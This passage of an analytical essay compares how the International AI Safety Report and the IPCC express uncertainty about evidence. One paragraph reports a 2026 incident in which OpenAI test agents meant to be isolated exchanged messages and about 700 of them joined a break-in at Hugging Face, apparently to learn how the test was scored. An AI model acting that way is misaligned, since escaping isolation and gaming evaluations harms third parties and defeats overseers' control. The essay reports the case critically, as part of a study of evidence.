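Incentives can also lower the likelihood ratio. If a company would publish a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 3. If commercial pressure raised the 30% to 60%, the ratio would fall to 1.5. One report would then raise the probability that the claim is true from 20% to only about 27%, and five independent reports would raise it to about 65%. Reports from five companies with separate data but the same reason to exaggerate are therefore weaker evidence than reports from five disinterested observers.

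Most reports are only partly independent of one another. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic each have their own data, but they may be watching the same attackers. Companies also exchange information, as Anthropic did with industry partners after the GTG-1002 case. If one of those partners later reported a similar operation, a careful reader would want to know whether it had found the attackers in its own records or started from Anthropic's.

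### Outside checks in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can easily verify some claims. Bengio and colleagues report that Google's AI agent Big Sleep helped find a serious flaw in a widely used database engine. They cite Google's announcement and the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The entry is good evidence that the flaw exists, but readers still have to take Google's word that AI helped find it.

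Government institutes can check developers' claims about capability by running their own tests. AISI, for example, tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on its cyber ranges and got results that didn't depend on Anthropic's or OpenAI's own scores. Such tests are probably the strongest outside check available for capability, but they provide little evidence about observed use, because the institute can't see what customers do with the model.

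Investigating a specific incident is harder, because the developer usually holds the records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

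The outside evidence for this incident was much better than for GTG-1002. A second organisation, METR, examined how the agents behaved and reasoned, and the victim, Hugging Face, gave its own account. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR presumably still needed OpenAI's records, so its account is not fully independent. An investigation that follows a public breach also can't reveal incidents that a company has kept to itself.

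Evaluators who work inside a company might find such incidents. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators at AI developers, and Anthropic committed to doing so. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match the commitment. These promises don't yet make either company's evidence more reliable. Their value will depend on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine and publish findings the company dislikes. Even then, each evaluator would see only one company's data.

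Legal duties could reduce selective disclosure because companies could no longer choose which incidents to report. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

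A duty to report incidents would supply the missing denominators only if developers also had to report how many users they had and how many accounts they examined. The duty might not cover misuse that a developer stopped before it caused serious harm. Reports to a regulator may also stay confidential. The regulator would then learn more about misuse, but a public assessment would still depend on what companies chose to publish.

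## How the International AI Safety Report words its uncertainty

Most policymakers read summaries of the tests, trials and company reports, not the originals. The International AI Safety Report uses ordinary English to express how certain its findings are. When the 2026 edition (Bengio et al.) calls evidence "strong" or says AI is "very likely" to have contributed to a trend, readers have to rely on the everyday meanings of those words.

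### Words without definitions

The 2026 Report's glossary has more than 150 entries, including "encryption", "privacy" and "probabilistic", but none for "likely", "confidence" or "strong evidence". The Report defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, yet its four sections on misuse give no numerical probability that any of the harms will happen.

The introduction and the description of the review process also contain no scale for confidence or likelihood. The opening pages of the 2024 and 2025 editions and the foreword to the UK government's First Key Update do not contain one either.

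The writers don't explain the omission in any of these places. Bengio comes closest in his foreword to the 2026 edition. He says the report added scenarios developed with the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled amateur forecasters, to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes "despite the uncertainty involved". The team evidently saw that readers needed help with uncertainty, but it added outside material instead of grading its own statements. It may have considered a scale and rejected it, but the foreword doesn't mention one.

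Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk in their chapter on risks "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". Readers therefore have to judge how probable the report considers a biological attack from the wording of the section on biological weapons, rather than from its inclusion.

### Adjectives, experts, gaps, scenarios and forecasts

The International AI Safety Report most often grades evidence by putting an adjective before the word "evidence". Its cyber section cites "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI. Readers can infer that the report treats this as settled for practical purposes, but not how many groups use AI or how much they gain from it. The same section cites "particularly strong evidence" that AI provides meaningful assistance in discovering software vulnerabilities. This second claim is not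 necessarily better established than the first, because nobody has said how to rank the two. The first is about observed use and rests mainly on threat reports, while the second is about what AI can contribute and rests largely on tests and demonstrations.

The 2026 Report uses "mixed" in at least two senses. It calls the evidence in biology mixed, but gives Anthropic's planning trial more weight than the older trials that found little or no effect. In its section on manipulation, it also calls the evidence mixed on whether AI becomes more persuasive when it tailors a message to the reader. Some studies found a gain of about 3 percentage points, others found a small gain or none, and the Report doesn't favour either group. "Mixed" therefore means roughly "evenly balanced" for tailored messages, but a policymaker who read it that way in biology would misunderstand the Report's view.

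"Limited" is harder still to interpret, because it can describe either the amount of research or the result. The International AI Safety Report finds "limited systematic evidence" that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world. Manipulation could still be widespread if hardly anybody has looked for it, but it probably isn't if many people have looked and found little. Both seem partly true here. AI companies did look and found little, but the report also notes that ethical concerns make realistic studies difficult. The word "limited" alone doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of research and how much from the results.

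Another device is to attribute a view to "some experts". The biology section contains two such views:

- AI makes it somewhat easier to develop biological or chemical weapons than internet access alone does.
- The remaining barriers, such as getting equipment and regulated materials, still pose significant challenges for novices.

The International AI Safety Report cites one source for the first view and three for the second. This suggests that both views have informed supporters, but not that the second is three times as common, because citation counts don't measure how many experts hold a view. The two groups may not even disagree, since a model could make a weapons project somewhat easier and still leave it far beyond most novices. The phrase also doesn't specify what kind of expert holds each view, which matters because a virologist and an AI researcher may know about different parts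 of the problem.

The 2026 Report heads a summary of what AI can and can't do with the phrase "Most experts agree". The summary cites no survey, so "most" is presumably the writers' own impression. That impression may well be accurate, since more than 100 experts contributed, but readers can't tell whether 55% or 95% of specialists hold the view.

Attribution is more useful when the writers explain the disagreement. In the executive summary of the interim edition, Bengio and his team wrote that researchers debated how likely hacking and biological attacks with AI were, often because they had different expectations about how fast AI would improve, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those steps would work. A policymaker whose advisers disagree can ask them what they expect on each of these points.

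Each section of the 2026 Report also has a passage headed "Evidence gaps". For biological and chemical weapons, the main gap is in knowing how much risk a model's capabilities create. Evaluators have paid less attention to chemical than to biological risks, and they usually test one tool at a time, although a real project might combine several. The Report concludes that it is unclear whether the evaluations "under- or overestimate risk". The passage is valuable because it warns readers against assuming that the error lies in a particular direction, and it shows researchers which studies to do next. But it comes several pages after the claims it qualifies, and the Report doesn't mark which of those claims it weakens, or by how much.

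The scenarios come from the OECD, which describes four ways AI capabilities might develop by 2030: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It gives each a historical analogue, comparing stalled progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, and accelerating progress to DNA sequencing. All four are "plausible", and the OECD assigns them no probabilities.

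None of the four scenarios is about misuse, so readers have to work out the implications themselves. In the stalled scenario, AI systems still can't stay coherent over longer, complex tasks. The International AI Safety Report cites much the same weakness to explain why autonomous cyberattacks remain limited. In the scenario of continued progress, AI can complete many digital tasks that would take a person a month. A reader can infer that the weakness might last until 2030 or disappear before then, but the scenarios don't show which is more likely. They also don't show how much damage attackers would do if it disappeared, because that depends on defenders too.

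The forecasts cited in the 2026 Report do include numbers. One comes from a pilot study of whether AI progress might speed up so much that six years' worth of advances would take only two. Specialists in forecasting AI gave this a median probability of 20%, and "superforecasters", generalists with a good record of prediction, gave it 8%. But this forecast, like the others in the chapter on capabilities, is about AI development, not crime or weapons.

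The clearest outside forecast about misuse in the 2026 edition is a quotation, apparently from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, that malign influence activities "will almost certainly increase in sophistication and volume". The quotation shows that an official body was confident, but the Report doesn't state what probability "almost certainly" stood for, whether it endorses the forecast, or whether AI is the reason for the expected increase. The First Key Update handled a similar phrase better by attaching a numerical range to the National Cyber Security Centre's "almost certainly".

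### The table of cyber threats

The official's forecast appears in a table in the cyber section of the 2026 Report. This table is the closest the Report comes to grading its claims about misuse. For each of four types of threat, it gives the trend between 2024 and 2025, what is known about attackers' use of AI, and how far AI may explain the trend.

| Threat | Observed trend | Confirmed AI capabilities | AI's part in the trend |
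|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | "Confirmed use" in real operations | "very likely to have contributed" |
| Influence operations | "Sustained high levels" | "Confirmed use" in real operations | "likely to have contributed" |
| Theft of data and login details | Increase | "indications" that AI can meaningfully assist attackers | Appears "limited" and "likely secondary to other factors" |
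| Development of attack tools | Increase | "indications" that AI can meaningfully assist attackers | Appears to have contributed, but "likely secondary" |

The International AI Safety Report gives phishing and deepfakes its highest grade because the work is "clearly within AI capabilities" and several sources report that multiple actors use AI for it. These are good reasons to think that AI played some part, but they reveal little about how large the part was. If phishing rose by 32%, AI would have contributed whether it accounted for one percentage point of the rise or 30. The actual 32% figure covers all attacks on accounts and passwords, and the company that supplied it wrote only that the escalation "may reflect adversaries' increasing use of AI". The report drew on other sources too, so its greater confidence could be reasonable, but it doesn't explain how it got from "may" to "very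 likely".

For influence operations, the International AI Safety Report uses the word "likely" and gives only one reason, that several sources report multiple actors using AI to increase the scale of their operations. It doesn't repeat that the work is clearly within AI's capabilities, although its section on manipulation shows that it is. The lower grade may reflect a real difference in the evidence, or the report may have left out a reason that applies to both rows. The entry in the "observed" column is also odd, because it is the official forecast and describes the level as high and sustained rather than rising, so it isn't clear what AI is supposed to have contributed to.

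The judgement on the theft of data and login details is much more reserved, although some of the evidence that attackers used AI is just as specific. One quotation describes an attacker who "relied heavily on Claude" to write malware, and another describes a ransomware group that deployed a destructive script probably written by AI. Using its reasoning about phishing, the report could have concluded that AI very likely contributed, since AI can write malicious code and three sources report attackers using it to do so. Instead, the report judged how much AI mattered compared with other causes. So "likely" refers to whether AI had an effect in the rows on phishing and influence operations, but to the relative size of that effect in the rows on hacking.

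On the development of attack tools, the International AI Safety Report says that attackers are exploiting newly disclosed flaws faster, which leaves defenders less time to patch them. It adds that it is unclear whether AI enabled substantial attacks "beyond the sophistication level of the attackers". This may be the most careful sentence in the table, because it distinguishes attackers who used AI from those who could do more because of it.

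The table resembles a grading scheme in several ways. The writers ask the same questions about every threat, separate the trend from its explanation, and put their judgement beside the quotations that support it. For phishing, a reader can infer a rough rule that a contribution is very likely if AI can do the task and several sources confirm that different attackers use AI for it. A critic could test that rule on the other rows, as above, and find where the writers departed from it, which a bare adjective such as "strong" wouldn't allow.

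A working scheme would also need definitions and a separate grade for the size of the effect. According to the caption, the assessment covers whether AI contributed "materially", but the word doesn't appear in the judgements. A reader relying on the caption might take "very likely to have contributed" to mean "very likely to have made a substantial difference", which is a much stronger claim.

According to the caption, phishing and other purely social attacks, which work by deceiving people, are outside the section's scope and are included only for comparison. The only "very likely" in the table therefore applies to a threat that the section doesn't otherwise cover. For hacking itself, the International AI Safety Report concludes that AI is probably a secondary cause.

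The "Evidence gaps" passage in the same section makes even the higher grades look uncertain. In it, the International AI Safety Report refers readers back to the table and states that threat reports and incident records "rarely allow for confident attribution". This is compatible with "very likely to have contributed" if any contribution counts, however small. But a policymaker who reads only the table gets a firmer impression than one who reads only the passage on gaps, and the report doesn't explain which takes precedence.

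The biology section has no such table judging, row by row, how far AI has changed the risk, though it includes a graph of test scores and a box on developers' decisions. Part of the reason must be that there is no observed trend in biological attacks to explain.

### Two claims from 2024 to 2026

A reader might compare editions to learn how the evidence has developed. The table below shows what the Report has said about cyberattacks and biological weapons in some of its most prominent passages, along with two findings from the body of the Key Updates.

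| Edition | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 (executive summary) | AI-enabled hacking "could emerge"; its likelihood is "debated among researchers" | The same sentence covers biological attacks |
| January 2025 (Chair's note) | Earlier advances "generated more evidence for risks such as cyber and biological attacks" | The same sentence covers biological attacks |
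| First Key Update, October 2025 | "new challenges"; AI will "almost certainly" make cyber offence more effective by 2027 | "new challenges" |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | No comparable statement quoted here | Three companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that models might help |
| February 2026 (sections on each risk) | "strong evidence" that attackers use AI; effect on scale and severity "remains uncertain" | Evidence of real-world uplift "is mixed"; "substantial uncertainty" about overall risk |

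Some of the variation comes from the type of passage, since a foreword is naturally vaguer than a section on a single risk. This doesn't explain the larger changes.

Between May 2024 and January 2025, the report's emphasis moved from debate about how likely attacks were to an increase in evidence. Bengio attributes the increase to advances in AI's scientific and programming capabilities, so the new evidence, like the old, was mostly about what models can do. It is unclear from the report whether researchers had become less divided about the likelihood of attacks. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2025 edition that the contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they had used the same words eight months earlier.

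The 2024 edition described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science" in its introductory list of points. The corresponding list in the 2025 edition has no such warning. The science is unlikely to have become settled in eight months, and the ministers who wrote a foreword to the 2025 edition still called it a field of active inquiry. The omission looks like an editorial change, but a reader who compared the two lists might conclude that the science had become more settled.

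The Key Updates introduced new kinds of evidence. For cyberattacks, they relayed an official forecast with a probability attached. For biological weapons, they reported that developers had tightened safeguards on their own models. They named the agency and the companies, so readers can tell what was new. The foreword to the UK government's First Key Update is less informative. In it, Bengio writes that models can now reason step by step and work autonomously for longer, and that these advances create "new challenges" for biological risks and cyber security. A challenge might be a demonstrated harm, a plausible danger or a problem for testers, so the phrase doesn't show whether the evidence had become stronger.

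The biggest change is in the 2026 verdict on cyberattacks. Hacking with AI went from something that "could emerge" to something for which there was "strong evidence". The wording changed because developers and security firms had published many more accounts of real attackers. The 2026 report is fairly clear about this. It lists growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks among the developments since the previous edition, and credits it to analyses by AI companies. But one quotation in the table of cyber threats describes how attackers adopted generative AI "throughout 2024", before the previous edition came out. Some of the apparent change in criminals' behaviour is therefore a change in what had been published about it.

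The 2026 report's conclusion on biology was based mainly on Anthropic's planning trial and better scores on written tests. The report identifies both, so readers can see that there was new evidence, but they can't easily see how much it changed the assessment because the same section describes AI's effect in several ways. A heading calls the evidence of uplift "mixed". Later, the section says that controlled studies and new tests "suggest" that AI can provide "substantially more" help with weapons development than the internet alone, though larger studies are needed to confirm this. A policymaker could accurately quote either description to a minister, but the two would give very different impressions.

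The 2026 Report describes the developers' decisions about biological weapons differently in different sections. In its list of key developments, tests could not rule out that models might "meaningfully help" novices. In the executive summary, the companies could not exclude that models might "assist" them, without "meaningfully". In the introduction, the companies were unable to "confidently rule out" the possibility. All three sentences are about the same decisions, so the differences must be due to drafting, even though they could affect the meaning. A model that saves a novice an afternoon of searching assists them, but perhaps not meaningfully, and a company that can't rule something out confidently might still think it improbable. A change of similar size between editions may therefore not reflect a change in the evidence.

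In January 2025, Bengio wrote of OpenAI's o3 model that there was "no information to confirm nor rule out" major new risks, which gives both possibilities equal weight. The prominent passages of the 2026 Report mention only that developers could not rule out a danger. A box in the biology section adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence of one. The shorter version is accurate but sounds more alarming, and people who read only the summary can't tell that the fuller description is more balanced.

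The International AI Safety Report has also changed how it describes agreement among its contributors. Earlier editions used the phrase "continue to disagree", whereas the conclusion of the 2026 Report notes that contributors differ on how severe the risks may become but finds "a high degree of convergence" on core findings. It then lists these findings: capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and risk management is improving but insufficient. None is specifically about cyberattacks or biological weapons, so the convergence can't be read as agreement on either. The new wording might reflect better evidence, the narrower range of topics, a different team of writers or a more optimistic drafter. The interim edition also had a section at the end headed "Differing views". The contents lists of the two full editions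 show no such section, though dissent could still appear in a footnote.

The "Updates" passages in the 2026 Report help with some of this, but they mostly list events since January 2025. The Report rarely compares an earlier judgement with the current one and explains why it changed. It comes closest in the section on future capabilities, which describes developments as largely consistent with the rapid progress outlined in the previous edition. A similar sentence about cyberattacks would have shown readers whether "strong evidence" was an upgrade, and from what.

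### What plain wording gains and loses

Plain wording lets a minister understand "strong evidence that criminals use AI" without consulting a key, and lets a writer give the reason for a doubt in the same sentence. Bengio and colleagues do this well when they write that the overall effect of AI on cyberattacks remains uncertain "because establishing causal effects is difficult". A policymaker can infer from that reason that more reports of attackers using AI won't settle the question, but couldn't infer this from a label such as "low confidence" alone.

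Ordinary words also protect against false precision. If the main evidence that AI helps people plan a biological attack is a trial with groups of eight to ten, a claimed 70% chance of significant uplift would look far more scientific than it was. Different kinds of evidence on misuse are hard to combine into a number, and experts would do it in different ways. Over 100 contributors will probably also find it easier to accept "mixed" than to agree on a percentage, which matters for a report that has to appear while its evidence is still current. But they may accept the word because each understands it differently.

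This ambiguity can affect decisions. Suppose that AI is "likely" to be driving a kind of fraud, and that a £10 million programme would prevent £15 million of losses if it is and nothing if it isn't. An official who takes "likely" to mean 55% expects the programme to save

0.55 × £15 million = £8.25 million

and rejects it. A colleague who takes it to mean 90% expects it to save

0.90 × £15 million = £13.5 million

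and approves it. They have read the same sentence, and may never discover that they disagree about what it means.

Plain wording can also hide how easily a statement could go out of date. The 2026 key point that AI systems "cannot yet" carry out cyberattacks autonomously has no qualification apart from "yet". It looks at least as firm as the claim that attackers use AI, for which the International AI Safety Report explicitly cites strong evidence. But a new model put the first claim out of date within two months. The second is much more durable, because new evidence is unlikely to show that the documented cases never happened.

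Vague statements about the future are also hard to check afterwards. Bengio and colleagues write that the risks from AI manipulation "could increase sharply" or might plateau. That fairly describes what anyone knew, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it. The forecasters who gave 20% and 8% for a dramatic acceleration in AI research took a bigger risk of being shown wrong. One outcome can't prove either number wrong, but comparing many such forecasts with what happened can show whose judgement to trust.

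## The IPCC's scales for confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body with 195 member governments, assesses research on climate change. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the IPCC defines what it means by "likely". It was founded in 1988 and publishes reports in cycles of about seven years. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III ways to limit climate change.

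*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. Confidence is a judgement, in words, of how valid a finding is. Likelihood is a probability, which authors give only if they can estimate one from the evidence.

### From evidence to confidence

Authors start by rating the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust. They consider four things:

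- **Type:** whether it consists of measurements, theory, models, an understood mechanism or expert judgement.
- **Amount:** how much of it there is.
- **Quality:** how good the methods and data are.
- **Consistency:** how far the results point the same way.

Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research reach the same result.

The authors then rate agreement among scientists in the field as low, medium or high. Agreement within the author team may differ.

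Teams use these two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. They have no formula for this, so two teams could give different levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement, although confidence should generally rise with both.

Authors can't always assign a confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them to assign one, or give a probability, when evidence is robust and agreement is high. If only one of these conditions holds, authors should do the same where possible. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only those two ratings. These rules cover six of the nine possible combinations of evidence and agreement. For the other three, such as limited evidence with medium agreement, authors have to use their own judgement.

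Low confidence in a claim means that the evidence is weak, not that the claim is probably false. Suppose a region has poor storm records because it has few weather stations. Authors would probably have low confidence that its storms have become stronger, and also low confidence that they have become weaker.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that authors can stay too close to the estimates in earlier reports. They suggest that each team member write down their own assessment before discussion starts.

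### When authors may give a probability

Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, so authors don't have to settle whether a probability is 65% or 67%.

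The ranges overlap. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". A reader who takes "likely" to mean 66–90% is assuming an upper limit that the scale doesn't have.

"About as likely as not" is only for outcomes whose probability the authors can estimate. A coin that has come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses has about a 50% chance of heads next time. Someone who has never seen the coin tossed and doesn't know whether it is bent might also say 50%, but only out of ignorance. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors who know that little to describe the evidence and agreement instead of giving a likelihood.

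How precise a statement can be depends on what the authors know:

| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood or hard to measure | Ratings for evidence and agreement |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, where possible |
| The approximate size, to an order of magnitude | Confidence, where possible |
| A range | A likelihood or probability for the range, where possible |
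| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, or percentiles from it |

For the last two rows, authors should have high or very high confidence in the finding, but they don't have to state it. A likelihood given without a confidence level therefore implies at least high confidence. This shortens the sentence, but only readers who know the rule will recognize the implied confidence.

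### Traceable accounts and statements of fact

For every key finding, the authors must write a traceable account in the relevant chapter, explaining how they rated the evidence and agreement. The account may also cover their assumptions and how they reconciled conflicting results. In the 2021 summary for policymakers, the IPCC lists the chapter sections behind each finding in curly brackets, so an official who doubts a "high confidence" rating can look up the reasons for it.

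A traceable account makes a judgement easier to criticise, but doesn't guarantee that another team would make the same one. Someone could accept every sentence of the account and still think "medium confidence" would have been fairer.

If the evidence and understanding are overwhelming, authors may leave out the qualifier and state the finding as fact. The IPCC's finding on human influence on the climate reached this point gradually. In its second assessment, in the mid-1990s, the IPCC concluded that the "balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence. In 2007 it judged it very likely that the increase in greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. In 2013 it judged human influence extremely likely to have been the dominant cause, and in 2021 it stated as fact that people had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

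These statements aren't perfectly comparable, because the wording of the claim changed as well as the label. Readers can still see that the lower limit of the probability rose from 90% in 2007 to 95% in 2013, but they can't make a similar comparison using the 1990s wording.

### Grading a finding about ocean warming

In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC calls it virtually certain that the top 700 metres of the ocean have warmed since the 1970s, and extremely likely that human influence is the main driver. Corrales Comment (2021), a local newspaper, reprinted this part of the summary.

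The sentence contains two claims, which climate scientists establish separately. Detection means showing that something has changed by more than natural fluctuations would plausibly produce. Attribution means working out how much each possible cause contributed to the change. Scientists can detect a change without knowing its cause.

For detection, the evidence includes temperature measurements from ships and, in recent decades, from thousands of drifting floats. Sea level provides a partly independent check, because water expands as it warms. The evidence is plentiful, varied and consistent, so a team following the 2010 rules could rate it as robust. Agreement among scientists is also high, which allows high or very high confidence. Because the measurements have known margins of error, the authors can also estimate a probability. They put it at 99% or more, which the IPCC calls "virtually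 certain".

Attribution needs an estimate of what would have happened without human influence. Nobody can observe that ocean, but climate models can simulate it. In a common method, researchers use models to calculate the pattern of warming that each cause should produce, and then look for the combination that best fits the measurements:

observed change = a × human pattern + b × natural pattern + natural fluctuation

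The natural pattern is the combined effect of the sun and volcanoes. If the whole plausible range for *a* is above zero, human influence has had a detectable effect on the ocean. If the range also includes 1, the size of the effect in the models is about right.

In the IPCC's usage, a "main driver" is responsible for more than half of a change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ocean had gained 100 units of heat and that the human contribution was between 70 and 120 units. (It could exceed 100 if volcanic eruptions had cooled the ocean slightly.) Human influence would be the main driver because the whole range is above 50. Saying it is "extremely likely" that human influence was the main driver means there is at least a 95% probability that people caused more than half of the warming, not that they caused 95% of it.

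The published sentence includes no ratings for evidence or agreement and no confidence level. Readers can infer that confidence was at least high because the sentence gives a likelihood without qualifying it.

The IPCC does not give a likelihood for every finding. In the same passage, it has high confidence that oxygen levels have dropped in many upper ocean regions, but gives no likelihood. It reports only "limited evidence, with medium agreement" for human influence on the loss of ice from Antarctica. The passage uses three ways to express certainty, depending on how much the IPCC knew.

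Attribution can also draw on weaker evidence if other evidence supports it. Researchers have studied many heatwaves and other extreme events to see whether climate change made them worse. The World Meteorological Organization's *Regional trends in extreme events in the IPCC 2021 report* acknowledges that these events are not representative and that the results may suffer from selection bias. But the results are consistent with what scientists expect from human influence. The mechanism is also well understood. The IPCC explains that a general warming shifts the whole range of temperatures upwards, which makes hot days more frequent. Based on more than the event studies alone, IPCC authors had high confidence that human-induced climate change was the main driver of the global increase in hot extremes.

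### How the rules developed

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the IPCC's first common guidance on uncertainty in 2000, for the Third Assessment Report. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in an academic book about the IPCC, describes it as wide-ranging advice on matching language to the type of uncertainty. Authors adapted the guidance chapter by chapter, but Working Group III didn't adopt it.

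The IPCC (2005) issued new guidance for the Fourth Assessment Report, but the working groups still used different scales. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2017) records that Working Group I mostly used likelihood, Working Group II combined likelihood with confidence, and Working Group III used only ratings for evidence and agreement. Confidence levels were also defined numerically at the time. "High confidence", for example, meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, so it closely resembled a likelihood.

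In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed how the IPCC worked. It found that IPCC authors had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them. Other statements were so vague that they were hard to refute, so authors could easily claim high confidence in them. For example, a prediction that climate change "could affect" farming in a region would be correct even if the effect were very small.

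The Council made six recommendations about uncertainty. It wanted every working group to rate evidence and agreement, and authors to leave a traceable account of how they reached their ratings. It advised authors to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and to stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. It also recommended stating likelihood in numbers as well as words, and using formal methods to collect expert judgements where practical.

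Mastrandrea and colleagues adopted much of this. They removed the numbers from the confidence scale, required traceable accounts for key findings, and told all three working groups to start from evidence and agreement. They encouraged formal methods for collecting expert judgements without requiring them.

The note was written for the Fifth Assessment Report, but an IPCC diagram of the Sixth's procedure confirms that it was also used for that report. It probably still applies to the Seventh, which is now in progress. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for two IPCC workshops in February 2026, cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements and mentions no replacement. Jim Skea chairs the IPCC, but the IPCC has not endorsed the briefing, so it isn't a formal ruling. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of Working Group I's draft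 for August to October 2026, which leaves that group little time to adopt a very different system.

Skea and colleagues think the IPCC could learn from GRADE, a method that medical researchers developed for judging how certain a body of evidence is. Reviewers using GRADE typically check for five weaknesses: bias in the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that only indirectly addresses the question, imprecise estimates, and selective publication of results. Similar checks could make it clearer why an IPCC team rated evidence "medium" rather than "robust", a choice that the 2010 note leaves largely to judgement.

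### What readers and authors make of the terms

A defined scale helps only if readers use the definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2009. They asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probabilities the authors had in mind. Some participants saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range in the sentence.

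People tended to interpret the IPCC's likelihood terms as closer to 50% than intended, underestimating "very likely" and overestimating "very unlikely". Their interpretations also varied with their views on climate change. These misreadings persisted even when people had the table available. Putting numbers in the sentence itself brought people's estimates closer to the official ranges and made them more consistent with one another.

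A larger 2014 study found the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries, covering 17 languages, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to English or to American readers. The participants were members of the public, though, and officials who read these reports for work might do better.

These results support the Council's advice to print the numbers, but the IPCC followed it only in part. According to the IPCC, the working groups' leaders promised to highlight the definitions more often and encouraged authors to give more precise probabilities where possible. Writing "very likely (90–100%)" in the sentence helps readers more than a definition in a footnote, and would add a few characters each time.

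Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors that readers may interpret the same likelihood term differently depending on how bad the outcome seems. "Unlikely" might suggest a different probability for a hurricane than for a shower. They suggest reporting both the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, for example, because people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

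There is less evidence about how people interpret confidence. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 sentences from the Sixth Assessment Report that ended with a confidence label. Three non-experts read a sample with the labels removed and guessed the correct label 36.3% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among the four labels. Three people are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the labels give readers information they couldn't easily work out from the sentence.

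IPCC authors have taken up the scales. *Uncertainty* cites research showing that they used calibrated terms more often, and in greater variety, in the Fifth Assessment Report than in the Fourth. In *Confident, likely, or both* (2020), Janzwood interviewed authors and analysed the language of the three special reports that followed the Fifth Assessment, which covered 1.5°C of warming, land, and the ocean and frozen regions. He found that the use of calibrated terms had increased again. Lacombe and colleagues cite his study as evidence that authors had broadly adopted the confidence scale.

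A team could use the scales more often without using them better, for example by putting "medium confidence" after every sentence without much thought. Janzwood notes criticism that authors had applied the system inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment and that the differences between its scales remained unclear.

### Two scales that are easily confused

The confusion arises because, in ordinary English, someone who is "highly confident" that it will rain thinks that rain is very likely. The IPCC asks readers to separate confidence from likelihood, but it also asks authors to have high confidence before they give a likelihood. An author might reasonably wonder whether to call a well-supported finding "very likely", "high confidence" or both.

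The distinction between confidence and likelihood is still worth keeping. A weather forecaster with decades of good data might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 30% and have high confidence in that figure. A single probability scale could not distinguish this forecast from a 30% guess by someone who hadn't looked at any data. Removing the numbers from the confidence scale in 2010 made the difference clearer in principle, but authors were still confused a decade later. Stating the confidence level beside every likelihood would probably help more, though it would make sentences longer.

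The working groups use the scales unevenly, which is partly a reasonable response to different evidence. Physicists can run a climate model many times and count the outcomes, whereas researchers who study why a government abandoned a carbon tax may have one case and several explanations. If both had to give probabilities, the policy researchers would be inventing numbers. The 2010 note deals with this by having everyone start by assessing evidence and agreement, then letting them stop at different stages.

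It doesn't deal with research that is hard to grade. *Uncertainty* reports criticism that the system marginalises interpretive social science, Indigenous knowledge and small studies by anthropologists, because their findings are hard to fit into the scales and so rarely become "key". Authors can describe such research in the chapter text without a label, which helps people who read the chapters, but most policymakers read the summary.

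### Severe outcomes with weak evidence

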